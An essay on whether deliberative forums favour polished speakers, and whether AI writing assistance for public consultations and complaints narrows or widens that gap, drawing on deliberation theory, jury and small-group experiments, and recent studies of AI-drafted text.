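The shopkeeper would have trouble getting a fair hearing even if nobody had ever built a chatbot. Deliberation is supposed to let the best reasons win, but critics have long suspected that it lets the best speakers win. The political scientist Lynn Sanders made this case in her 1997 article "Against Deliberation". The political theorist Iris Marion Young made it in a 1996 essay, "Communication and the Other", and in her book *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000). Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

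1. Deliberative forums reward speech that is calm, general and well ordered.
2. How well people command this style depends on their education, class, gender and first language.
3. Listeners tend to mistake command of the style for the merit of what someone says.
4. So a discussion in which everyone has the same right to speak still reproduces the inequalities of the society around it.

In passages that Levine quotes, Sanders calls deliberation a request for talk that is "rational, contained, and oriented to a shared problem". She thinks this implicitly excludes talk that is impassioned, extreme or the product of particular interests. In her book chapter *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young similarly criticises theorists who ask citizens to put aside their local loyalties and look for what they have in common. By that standard, a shopkeeper who says "my customers can't walk that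 far" contributes less than someone who says "the scheme benefits the city as a whole", even though the council probably knows less about the shopkeeper's customers than about the general case for its own plan.

In her 1996 essay, Young also argues that formal discussion values assertive and confrontational speech over tentative or conciliatory speech, a preference that usually favours men. Sanders observes that people who already talk in measured, reasonable terms seem to be behaving democratically before anyone has considered what they said.

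Sanders also argues, more pessimistically, that listeners may ignore a person however good her reasons are and however skilfully she puts them, because prejudice doesn't enter a discussion as an argument that somebody could refute. She writes that "one cannot counter a pernicious group dynamic with a good reason". If she is right, the shopkeeper could learn to argue as well as a barrister, or have an AI argue for her, and still be ignored.

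Levine takes these worries seriously, and he and Rose Marie Nierras found that many activists from the Global South shared them. But he points out that privileged people also avoid giving reasons. Autocrats say "because I said so", and ordinary people have long demanded explanations from rulers who would rather not give them. If a council closed the street without explanation, the shopkeeper would have no reasons to dispute. The objection is therefore stronger against particular ways of running a discussion than against asking for reasons.

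### From the door to the minutes

Young distinguished external exclusion, which keeps people out of a discussion, from internal exclusion, which lets them in but denies them a hearing. Chambers (2007) writes in *Public Reason that Speaks to People* that earlier theorists of deliberation had largely overlooked internal exclusion. Dividing the problem further is useful because a remedy for one disadvantage may do nothing for another.

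Some people never take part in a deliberation. A hearing on a weekday afternoon costs the shopkeeper half a day's takings. Choosing participants at random avoids this bias towards people with free time, but the sample can still include very few members of a small group. Indigenous people made up about 2.5% of Australia's population in 2001, so a proportional sample of 200 would have included about five of them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the organisers of the 2001 deliberative polls on reconciliation over-sampled them. It also suggests selecting for characteristics that matter to the issue. For the street, those might include running a shop there or being unable to walk far.

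People admitted to a deliberation may still not get to speak, because time is short, confident speakers use a lot of it, and others interrupt. A written consultation avoids the competition for speaking time, though an official still has limited attention to divide among the 4,000 comments.

Even when the rules give everyone equal time to speak, a person can also get no uptake, meaning that nobody takes what she says seriously or responds to it. Lupia and Norton argue in *Inequality is Always in the Room* (2017) that listeners begin to interpret a speaker's body and clothes before she speaks. Listeners also have limited attention, and they stop listening when somebody repeats a familiar point or when they are preparing their own reply.

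Finally, people may get a hearing in a forum only if they speak in someone else's manner. In the chapter *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, the linguist Sharoff (2026) describes how professional groups develop their own varieties of language. An ordinary speaker might wonder "how quickly cracks grow in glass", while an engineer writes "glass crack growth rate". The engineer's term is compact and fits into an equation, but it leaves out the grammar that shows what is growing and where. A transport planner may likewise write "kerbside loading provision" where the shopkeeper would say "somewhere for the van to stop". Sharoff notes that people often don't take an idea seriously until somebody has put it in the proper terms.

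Uptake and manner are easy to confuse because listeners sometimes dismiss people for speaking in the wrong manner. But listeners may still ignore a woman who has mastered planning jargon. They might also give the shopkeeper a respectful hearing for a statement that no longer expresses what she meant.

### Juries, and ninety-four groups of five

Sanders drew on studies of juries, mostly mock juries. *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (Siu, 2017) summarises their results. Men spoke more than women, and jurors with more education, higher incomes or higher-status jobs spoke more than other jurors. The foreperson was almost always a man, usually with an advantage in education, income and occupation. Jurors who talked more also had more influence. Better-educated jurors discussed the facts and the law more often, but contributed only slightly more facts.

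These studies date mostly from the 1950s to the 1980s, and the link between talking and influence is a correlation, so the talkative jurors may have had better arguments. An experiment can address part of this problem by randomly assigning people to groups.

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, with zero to five women in each. Each group had to choose the "most just" way to share the money its members would later earn from work they had not yet been told about. Some groups decided by majority and others had to be unanimous. Nobody moderated the discussions, which lasted 25 minutes on average. The table shows the average man's and the average woman's share of the talking in mixed groups, where an equal share would be 20%.

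| Women in the group | Majority rule: average man | Majority rule: average woman | Unanimity: average man | Unanimity: average woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

Women spoke significantly less than men in five of the eight combinations, and men never spoke significantly less than women. Under majority rule, a woman alone among four men did only 13% of the talking. Requiring unanimity helped her, probably because the group couldn't finish without her vote, but it helped a lone man just as much, and he did nearly 29% of the talking among four women.

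Afterwards, participants privately named the most influential member of their group. Under majority rule, the only woman in a group was never named most often. Karpowitz and colleagues estimate that differences in speaking time account for 59% of the effect of group composition and voting rule on the influence gap between men and women. That estimate is less certain than the figures in the table, because the researchers didn't assign speaking time at random. They checked whether women spoke less because they held different views about redistribution or because others had already made their points, and neither explained the difference.

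Interruptions seem to be part of the mechanism. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, found that in groups with few women and majority rule, hostile interruptions of women outweighed supportive ones. These women then came to seem less influential, both to themselves and to others. When decisions had to be unanimous, or more women were present, supportive interruptions outweighed hostile ones.

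This is good evidence that equal rights to speak don't produce equal speaking time, but weaker evidence that listeners mistake style for merit, since nobody varied the style while keeping the argument the same. The 2012 study also recruited only white participants, so it can't show how race affects discussion, and its groups didn't differ systematically by class or first language. Sanders and Young's second and third premises are plausible for someone like the shopkeeper, but these experiments don't test them.

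Women spoke longest in groups without men, which gives some support to Deveaux's suggestion, in *Effective Deliberative Inclusion of Women in Contexts of Traditional Political Authority* (2016), that women deliberate separately as well as alongside men. She considers rural South Africa, where traditional councils control land on which many poor women depend. Inviting those women into the councils' discussions may change little, because they would still depend on the men in the room. The city could likewise hold a session for the street's traders, in the languages they speak, before the public hearing. This might give the shopkeeper more chance to talk, but the councillors would still have to listen to what the traders said there.

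### What a moderator can do

Organisers of Deliberative Polls reply that the critics are describing badly run discussions. Siu, the deputy director of the Stanford centre that specialises in these polls, analysed five of them, with 1,474 participants in 99 small groups. Four took place online by voice and one face to face. Men and women didn't differ significantly in how long or how often they spoke. In the poll on health care and education, non-white participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes and white participants for 13.

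Opinion also did not consistently shift towards the views of privileged participants. Small groups moved closer to men's average opinion 51.5% of the time, to white participants' average opinion 48.4% of the time and to graduates' average opinion 54.2% of the time, all close to the 50% expected by chance. The figure for graduates varied considerably between polls, however, and reached 71.4% in one.

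Siu's most surprising result is that groups with more graduates gave fewer reasons for their statements, as did groups with more white participants. Siu suggests that people who expect others to respect their opinions may see less need to justify them, which fits Levine's point about privilege. If so, Sanders and Young are wrong to associate giving reasons with the privileged. They may still be right about the style in which people give reasons, because Siu's coders counted reasons and didn't judge how polished they sounded.

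The evidence is thinner than it first appears. According to Siu's endnotes, the comparisons of individual speaking time come from only two of the five polls, and the comparison by income comes from one. The groups were also only 18% non-white, compared with 28% in a national survey from the same period. Still, the 94 unmoderated groups lacked the polls' briefing materials, experts and trained moderators, who drew out quiet participants. The two sets of results are compatible, and together they suggest that a forum's design matters a great deal. An ordinary public hearing, where anyone who attends can queue to speak, has almost none of these protections.

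Text-only forums don't give everyone an equal voice, even though nobody can interrupt a typed comment. *Demographics and (Equal?) Voice* (Kennedy, Sokhey and colleagues, 2019) reports on 1,609 people in 275 moderated, text-only discussions. Women posted 8% fewer comments than men, but theirs were longer, so they wrote about as much overall. Non-white participants wrote about 17% fewer words than white participants and were less satisfied with the outcome. People over 65 wrote about 24% fewer words than those under 30, so the shopkeeper's older customers may be among those a text-only forum serves worst. The reasons for these differences are uncertain, because participants weren't assigned to sessions at random and three-quarters of them were under 30.

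### Greeting, rhetoric and narrative

Young wanted to keep argument and add greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to it, as ways for people to communicate when they share few assumptions. *Elements of communicative democracy*, a page from an Evergreen State College course wiki, quotes her proposal.

Greeting means publicly acknowledging the people one hopes to persuade. Before presenting traffic figures, a councillor might say that the traders in the room will bear much of the cost and that she has come to hear from them. Chambers says she once wondered what greeting had to do with democracy, but she came to agree with Young that reasons achieve little between people who don't recognise one another as worth addressing. A greeting has to be meant for somebody, so the sympathetic opening that a chatbot attaches to every reply wouldn't count.

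Chambers finds three arguments for rhetoric in Young. The first is that dispassionate speech is often a rhetorical device, because it makes a self-interested claim sound neutral. A landlord who expects higher rents from the closure can write calmly about "improving the public realm". The second is that attempts to define a neutral way of speaking tend to disqualify people with less power, who speak differently. The third is that a speaker who chooses her words for a particular audience has to consider what those people need, which a speaker with no audience in mind can neglect. Chambers thinks the third argument has influenced deliberative theory most.

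Young says narrative does three things, which The Evergreen State College also lists. It reveals what life is like in a particular social position, shows where people's values come from, and conveys what they know about society as a whole from their position. From the story of the customer who has come to the shop every Tuesday for years and can't walk far, councillors can learn what a walk from the car park means to her. The story may also explain why the shopkeeper values a street where somebody would notice if an old woman stopped coming. And it contains knowledge about buses, kerbs and delivery times that no single council department is likely to have.

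Sanders went further than Young by proposing testimony as an alternative model, in which people tell others how things look to them without first having to show that their concern is a common one.

Defenders of argument answer that rhetoric and stories can mislead. One customer's moving story doesn't show how many others are like her, and the Zurich researchers' comments on Reddit showed how easily a persuader can invent a survivor. Young, whose book has a section on the dangers of manipulation and deceit, replies that arguments can deceive too, and that the remedy for both is criticism. This is partly right, but criticising a story is socially harder. An engineer can dispute the width of the back lane without offending anyone, but a resident who asks whether the old woman really exists may look heartless.

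Storytelling is also a skill, and professional campaigners are better at it than a shy person with a dull but important objection to the loading hours. Letting people tell stories in the forum could help some of those whom formal argument excludes, but it could also give skilled performers another advantage.

The defenders also reply that a forum can become fairer without demoting argument. The experiments support this, since voting rules, moderators and the mix of people all made a difference. But such reforms mostly address access, speaking time and perhaps uptake. They don't help a person who has to speak in someone else's manner, which was Young's particular concern. Wu (2022), a philosopher in Taiwan, takes a middle position in *論審議的多元溝通模式*, an article on plural modes of communication in deliberation. She would admit rhetoric and narrative that meet certain minimum standards, and use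 them at the stages of a decision they suit. A council might collect stories while finding out what the closure would do, then ask for arguments when comparing the options.

### Turning a story into an argument

Sharoff suggests a different approach, in which language models would turn emotional or personal stories into structured arguments that institutions can use. He writes that stories help people understand one another, but that deliberative forums often favour formal reasoning. He doesn't test the proposal.

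The shopkeeper might tell a model, in her own language: "She comes every Tuesday. She can't walk from the car park. If her son can't drop her at my door, she won't come, and I don't know who else she talks to all week." The model might write: "The proposed closure would disproportionately affect residents with limited mobility. The council should consider retaining access for vehicles carrying disabled passengers."

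There are good reasons for the conversion. The draft contains a request that the council can grant, which the story never quite makes, and a planner will know which part of the scheme it concerns. The consultation closes in a few weeks, and officials won't learn to value other ways of speaking by then, so telling the shopkeeper to wait for a better norm would sacrifice her interests to a principle. She already had a reason, and the model may only have made it explicit. If everyone can easily produce this style, it should also stop showing who is educated, and officials might start judging comments by their content.

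The opposing case is that the model helps her comply with the norm Young objected to but leaves the norm in place. The council will receive thousands of tidy comments and may conclude that its process excludes nobody. A resident who sends an unconverted story will look more careless than before, because she could have converted it with a free tool. Someone who distrusts AI must choose between using it and looking careless. Sharoff himself cites a survey of 1,850 Germans by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, which found that people were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI facilitated it.

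The conversion also changes what she says. "Residents with limited mobility" is a category, and the council can answer it with a statistic about how few such residents live nearby. The draft leaves out the woman who talks to nobody else all week, and with her the suggestion that the shop is more than a place to buy things. It also omits how the shopkeeper knows this, which is that she is there every Tuesday. The council receives a general claim that anybody could have made, which is weaker evidence than the story. Models may make such losses more likely, since Sharoff notes that they tend to replace less common expressions with more common ones.

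Chambers's reading of Young is awkward for both sides. She insists that having good reasons is different from speaking in a particular style. If so, a model could change the style and keep the reasons, as Sharoff hopes. But the officials could also have found those reasons in the original, and it is unclear why the shopkeeper should have to convert it. If the story instead conveys something that no argument can, the conversion will lose it however good the model becomes. The example suggests that both are partly true, since the request for vehicle access survives the conversion but the old woman's loneliness doesn't.

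One response is for institutions to do more of the adapting. Sharoff describes iDem, an EU-funded project that uses models to simplify official language for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. The project assessed sentences from European Parliament and United Nations documents and found that 92% to 96% needed simplifying, depending on the source and the language. The city could use a model to rewrite its own plan before asking residents to rewrite their replies. Officials could also use a model to explain what a story implies for the scheme, while still reading the story itself. The shopkeeper could then keep her own words, and officials, whose job is to understand her, would do the extra work.

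She might still want the formal version. Sharoff warns that a model summarising comments for a council may overlook informal ones, so she has a practical reason to sound like an official. It would be patronising to refuse her this for the sake of authenticity, especially when the traders' association can pay somebody to write in the same style. But letting her choose a formal style is different from requiring one. The council could let her attach her story, in her own language, to the argument the model made from it, and tell officials to read both.

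None of this answers Sanders's more pessimistic claim. A councillor who is impressed by the draft may invite the shopkeeper to speak at the hearing, where she will have three minutes to speak in her own English. If he listens less carefully once he hears her accent, a better draft can't help. Another trader may have sent in only a personal story. If officials act on the shopkeeper's version and dismiss the other as an anecdote, the model has helped the shopkeeper, but other traders still face the same barrier.

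## Whether AI drafting narrows or widens the gap between speakers

The shopkeeper can ask a model for help with her comment, but so can a retired lawyer who supports the closure. Whether AI drafting narrows the gap between people like her and people like him depends on how much each group gains from it and how many in each group use it. Researchers have measured the gains fairly well but know much less about who uses it.

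### The same writers in two versions

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in the UK with 2,939 writers. The main one had 1,501 writers, who matched the population in age, gender and race. Each received three political propositions, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then received the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph and wrote its own version, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion.

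Participants edited only 23% of the AI drafts, and most of the edits were small. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in about 16%. Convenience doesn't explain this preference, because they had already written their own versions. About half the time they chose the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words had.

A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities without knowing that AI might have written some of them. Röttger and colleagues compared the ratings of each writer's own text and the AI-assisted text, leaving out cases where the writer had preferred their own. They found systematic differences, which they call distortions, on all 29 qualities.

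Writers seemed more educated (odds ratio 5.3), richer (4.4) and more likely to be native speakers of English (4.1) when they used AI. These ratios compare odds rather than probabilities. If a reader would otherwise have seen a 50% chance that a writer was a native speaker, an odds ratio of 4.1 would raise that to about 80%.

On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer. Their writers seemed 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic, but also 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. The average shift across the 20 qualities rated on such scales was between 8.6 and 8.8 points for all three models, so the choice of model made little difference.

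The writer's input made much more difference. The average shift was 10.5 points when the model received only a rating and 10.2 when it received bullet points, but 6.0 when it had to improve a full paragraph and 4.8 when it had to rewrite one. The lawyer would probably paste in a finished comment. If the shopkeeper gives the model only rough notes, it will change how she comes across much more than how the lawyer does.

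The change may be what she needs if officials favour the educated style that Young criticised them for rewarding. But the council ought to know if the closure would fall hardest on traders with low incomes and little English, and this is harder to see when all the comments seem to come from well-paid graduates. Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made readers' impressions of writers less accurate, judged against what the writers had reported about themselves.

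### Most help for the weakest drafts

AI drafting narrows the differences in how writers come across, mostly by raising the lowest ratings. Writers whose own paragraphs made them sound relatively unconfident (the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while those who already sounded confident (the 90th percentile) gained only 2.6. The same pattern appeared for every quality that readers rated on a scale or in ordered categories, including education and income.

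Part of the 18.3 points is probably regression to the mean. Only about ten readers rated each paragraph, so some paragraphs scored low partly by bad luck, and a second text by the same writer would have scored higher even without AI. The comparison is also between weak and strong paragraphs, which is different from comparing disadvantaged and privileged people, because some graduates write timidly and some people who left school at sixteen write forcefully.

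*Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* reports another experiment, which did compare people by education. Participants with more education outperformed those with less by 0.548 standard deviations without AI and by 0.139 with it. AI closed about three-quarters of the gap, and both groups improved. The task was a general exercise, not a political comment, but the result makes it more plausible that the shopkeeper would gain more than the lawyer.

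### Whether readers act on the impression

Two further experiments by Röttger and colleagues tested whether these impressions have consequences. In one, 802 new readers received 20p for each paragraph they read and chose how much of the money to give the writer. The researchers told them that the writer would receive three times that amount and could send some back, so a larger payment showed more trust. Readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more than unassisted ones. In the other, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved their ratings 1.41 points further than human ones.

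The researchers chose 200 pairs of paragraphs in which AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer most, and 200 in which it had changed them least.

| Amount of distortion | Extra trust in the AI-assisted writer | Extra persuasion by the AI-assisted text |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.58p | None detectable |
| High | 2.49p | 2.87 points |

They conclude that the advantage comes specifically from AI that distorts, not from AI assistance in general. Another reading is at least as plausible. They measured distortion by how far the AI's version departed from the writer's own paragraph, and it departed most when that paragraph was weak. The high-distortion pairs therefore probably include many poor paragraphs, which any competent rewriting would have made more persuasive. If so, the table mostly shows that AI helped the writers who needed it. We can't tell from the experiments which reading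 is right, because nobody randomly assigned the amount of distortion.

Both readings may apply to the shopkeeper. Her draft might win a councillor's trust for the good reason that it finally makes her point about deliveries clear, but partly also because he takes her for a graduate, which shouldn't count.

### A warning, an instruction and a filter

On a scale from 0 to 100, the writers' average tolerance was 80.8 for AI that made their writing clearer, but only 35.0 for AI that made their political views seem more extreme. They still accepted drafts that made their views seem more extreme, so Röttger and colleagues tried three ways to prevent this.

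The researchers first tried a pop-up message, which told some of 669 new writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, that it tends to make writing clearer, or both. The writers had to acknowledge the message before editing and again before choosing a version. The message had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI draft or preferred it.

In the next experiment, with 769 writers, the researchers added a 113-word instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's position. Writers still seemed 6.2 points more extreme, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from the 7.4 points without the instruction.

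Filtering the drafts worked better. The researchers used the ratings from their main experiment to train two more models. One predicted how extreme readers would find a draft, and the other used the writer's bullet points to predict how extreme they would have found a paragraph she wrote herself. The drafting model then produced several candidates, and the system chose the one whose predicted rating was closest to the prediction for her own paragraph. This cut the distortion from 7.4 points to 3.4.

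With the filter, writers also preferred the drafts to their own text less often, in 48.8% of cases compared with 58.9% without it. The boost that AI gave to writers' apparent confidence and clarity shrank by about 27%. Readers tend to see confident writers as more extreme, so it is hard to reduce one impression without reducing the other. A company that competes for users has little reason to adopt such a filter. A council that offered residents its own drafting tool could adopt one more easily, because it wants to learn what residents think and doesn't need them to love the drafts.

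### Sameness and changed meaning

AI assistance also made writers seem more alike. On 22 of the 29 qualities, readers' ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs varied significantly less than their ratings of the human ones. An official with 4,000 comments to read may mistake such similar texts for an organized campaign, or skim them because they seem repetitive.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that AI can change what a text means as well as how it sounds. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised after an expert commented on each one. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to three newer models with various instructions, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

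The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction. The models did this even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped the word "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the reason became "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

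Even when told to make minimal edits, the models removed between 31% and 56% of the pronouns. Essays that a model had edited or largely written contained fewer arguments from personal experience and more from statistics and logic. Similar edits could remove the shopkeeper's mention of the customer who comes every Tuesday. Someone with good English would notice that loss or the reversed comparison, but the shopkeeper might send the comment without seeing either. The people who gain most from a draft may therefore also be the least able to catch its mistakes.

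Röttger and colleagues suggest that people may edit more carefully when more is at stake, but evidence from scientific reviewing gives some reason to doubt this. Abdulhai and colleagues examined 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. Each paper had one review by a person and one that detection software attributed to a model. Senior colleagues could see the reviewers' names, so the reviewers had a reputation to protect. Still, scores in the reviews attributed to a model were a point higher on average, and the clarity and importance of the research counted for less in them.

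### More extreme or more neutral?

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment whose result seems to contradict the British one. They asked 100 Americans, all native English speakers, to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini to use however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 used it for less than 40% of their text, and 12 of those 28 wouldn't let it write any. The other 27 relied on it heavily, and their essays were 68.9% more likely to take a neutral position than the essays of people who had no AI. This is a relative increase, so a neutral share of 30%, for example, would rise to about 51%.

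AI made opinions seem more extreme in one study and more neutral in the other, most likely because the models received different input. The British writers had settled on a position before the model wrote anything, and the model received it as a rating, as reasons or as a full paragraph. A model may well sharpen an opinion that it receives. The Americans could give the model an open question without stating a position, and a model will often respond to that by setting out both sides.

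The two studies also measured different things. In the British study, people rated how extreme a writer seemed compared with the same writer's own text. The American study used another model to sort the essays into for, against and neutral, and compared essays by different people. The researchers did not randomly assign heavy use, so the people most willing to let the model write may have been those with no strong view about money and happiness, whose essays would have been more neutral anyway. Heavy users reported that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else.

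The edited essays about self-driving cars fit this explanation less well, because their writers had already taken a side and the models still tended to move them towards support for the technology. A better test would ask everyone the same question and randomly assign some people to state an opinion before the model starts. Until someone runs it, a council that wants to know what residents think would be wise to ask them for a plain "for" or "against", given without a model's help.

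### When a larger gain isn't enough

Even if AI helps weaker writers most, the gap between two groups can grow when the stronger group uses it more. Suppose officials scored every comment about the street out of 100. Group A, whose residents are used to writing to officials, averages 70 without AI and 75 with it. Group B averages 50 without AI and 70 with it, a gain four times as large. The table shows what happens to the gap at different levels of use.

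| Share of A using AI | Share of B using AI | A's average | B's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| 60% | 30% | 73 | 56 | 17 |
| 60% | 15% | 73 | 53 | 20 |
| 60% | 10% | 73 | 52 | 21 |
| 100% | 100% | 75 | 70 | 5 |

If *a* and *b* are the fractions of groups A and B that use AI, the gap is 20 + 5*a* − 20*b*. AI use narrows the gap when *b* is more than a quarter of *a*. For example, if 60% of group A uses AI, the gap narrows when more than 15% of group B does too.

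In this example, group B's larger gain from AI makes up for much of its lower use. But the averages don't show how people who don't use AI fare. In the second row, the gap between the groups falls to 17 points, yet the 70% of group B who still write unaided fall further behind. They still score 50 while group A's average rises to 73, so they trail it by 23 points, up from 20 before anyone had a model. They include people who distrust AI, can't afford a device or have never heard that a model could help them.

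### Who uses AI to write

Consumer complaints give some idea of who uses AI to write. Researchers at Stanford and two other universities estimated how much of the text in 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau came from AI. By September 2024 the figure was about 18%, and higher in urban areas, according to heise online's *US study*. Fast Feed's *Researchers surprised to find less-educated areas adopting AI writing tools faster* gives 19.9% for less educated areas and 17.4% for more educated ones.

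If groups A and B used AI at those rates, the gap in the example would fall from 20 points to about 17. But the figures describe areas, not individuals, so the heaviest users in a less educated area may be its best-educated residents. The data are also two years old and cover only people who complained.

Complaints have risen steeply in many places. The researcher Chris Schmitz collected 84 possible cases of "agentic flooding", in which AI tools may be swamping a public service with requests, from 11 jurisdictions. In most of them, numbers were roughly flat until 2022 and then rose faster and faster. Complaints to Britain's housing ombudsman, for example, rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to a September 2026 report on his paper by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Schmitz doesn't claim that AI caused the increases. Complaints to the European Ombudsman rose by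 54% in 2025, and the office says chatbots are directing more people to it, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

Some of these complainants probably had grievances before but couldn't put them in writing. Local Government Lawyer notes that many people lack the time or expertise for a written submission, and that unfamiliar procedures put others off. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) tells agencies that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words. If people like this account for much of the surge, AI is narrowing a gap that comparing essays could not reveal, because these people would otherwise have written nothing. But the totals don't show how much of the surge comes from them and how much from experienced complainers who now write five letters instead of one.

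### Who profits from it

AI may help weaker performers most when they can copy its answer. In *AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI at work, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that novices tend to gain most on simple tasks, while the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. They warn that some of the novices' gains may come from "passive pasting", in which people hand in the model's text unchanged. More than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple tasks, so the impression that AI narrows gaps in performance may partly reflect what researchers chose to test.

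Speakers in a live debate cannot paste in text written by AI. For *When GenAI increases inequality*, Roldán-Monés (2024) organised a debating competition for 142 students at two Spanish universities in the spring of 2023. After a first round without AI, half of the students received 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and could use it to prepare for the next rounds. The students debated one on one about questions such as rent control, with three minutes for an opening statement and two for refutation. Three expert judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored a recording of each debate.

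ChatGPT raised scores by 2.2% on average, too little to distinguish from chance. But among students who had been in the top half in the first round, those with ChatGPT scored 5.2% higher than those without. Students in the bottom half gained nothing overall. ChatGPT helped them only to present their position more clearly, while it helped the stronger students with their evidence, rhetoric, refutation and arguments. The stronger students were apparently better at getting useful material from it and telling good material from bad.

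The model was an early one, and fewer than half of the students had used it before. A current model would give weaker debaters better material, and the results might depend less on how skilfully they question it. It still couldn't answer an opponent for them during a debate. The shopkeeper can use the model's full abilities in a written comment, but at the public hearing she will have three minutes to speak and must rely on her own English. The lawyer could use a model to find objections to his argument the evening before the hearing and arrive with his answers ready. AI may therefore narrow the gap between them in the written consultation and widen it at the hearing.

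Research papers are a rare case with data on both AI use and reward. In *Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI?*, Khan, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) analysed 238,218 computer science articles published between 2021 and 2025, using a detector that scores how much a text resembles AI writing. They conclude that authors in what they call the Global East took up AI writing more than Western authors did, but that Western authors gained more citations for each unit of AI-like style. The difference in uptake was only marginally significant (p = 0.068), and it wasn't significant when the detector simply classed each text as human or AI. The citation finding is a correlation. Still, the results show how the arithmetic of the example can be reversed, with the disadvantaged group using AI more and benefiting from it less.

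A study of 69,209 health informatics papers is somewhat more encouraging. In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that AI-assisted papers more often had first authors working outside English-speaking countries. These papers did not receive consistently more or fewer citations than papers without AI assistance over equal periods after publication. AI may have helped more researchers outside English-speaking countries to publish without giving them an advantage in citations.

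### When polish stops counting

The levelling may not last, because readers can change what they look for. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan summarises a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of five million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs on Freelancer.com. Applicants who used AI were 51% more likely to get a reply. But the correlation between tailoring a letter to the job and getting a reply fell by 51%, and employers paid more attention to applicants' work history.

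If councillors respond in the same way, differences in polish will no longer count against the shopkeeper. But councillors still have to decide which of 4,000 comments to take seriously. If they rely on job titles, letterheads and names they know, the lawyer and the traders' association will regain their advantage, and the shopkeeper will lose the benefit of her good draft. They could instead look for details that only someone on that street would know, which would favour her if the model hadn't edited them out.

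### Paying for a better model

Even when everyone has access to AI, some people can have better tools than others. Feng and colleagues warn that researchers with better tools may produce work faster and increase their lead. But the quality of the model may not matter much for a short comment. The three models in the British study changed readers' impressions by almost the same amount, so the shopkeeper could probably get most of the polish AI can offer from a free model.

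Stronger models matter more for the work behind a comment, such as reading the council's traffic survey, finding an error in it and checking a rule about disabled access. Suppose group A pays for a stronger model and gains 10 points from it instead of 5. If 60% of group A uses it, the break-even point for group B doubles to 30%. At that level of use, the gap would stay at 20 points instead of narrowing to 17 as before.

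Mistakes also harm some people more than others. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of local government lawyers in Britain, says that AI tools sometimes support complaints with case law from Canada or with cases that don't exist. The retired lawyer would notice a Canadian precedent, but the shopkeeper would miss it, and an official who spotted it might take the rest of her comment less seriously.

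### Web forms and word limits

Commentators have begun to call the large volume of AI-written letters to British public bodies "AI clog". In a Guardian report of November 2026, which InternetUA republished in Ukrainian, Evans says that complaints to local authorities used to average about two pages and that most are now ten times as long. The longest she knows of is about 200 pages. Councils get no extra money for extra complaints, and Britain's information regulator advises that staff must still respond to requests that seem to come from AI and contain errors.

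The council in Dorset received 2,400 complaints in 2025–26, up from fewer than 800 five years earlier, according to the local radio station Keep 106. Entering them into the system alone takes up all of one officer's time. Senior officers want to stop accepting official complaints by email and require the council's electronic form instead, which has worried some councillors. According to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Guardian report, other public bodies have set word limits or fixed templates, and Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to condense long emails and draft first replies. The law firm CMS also suggests structured formats and reasonable word limits in *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*.

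Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals over failed requests for information, stopped accepting appeals by email in April 2026, so people now have to use a web form or the post. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes officials' internal messages about the change. One official doubted it would achieve much, since anybody can paste AI text into a form. Another replied that the form would at least make the actual submission quicker to find. A third pointed out that the form already had a word limit, but wanted exceptions for people who weren't "tech savvy". A colleague raised accessibility and the office's legal duty to promote equality. The office says the process remains accessible and its access officer helps people with disabilities.

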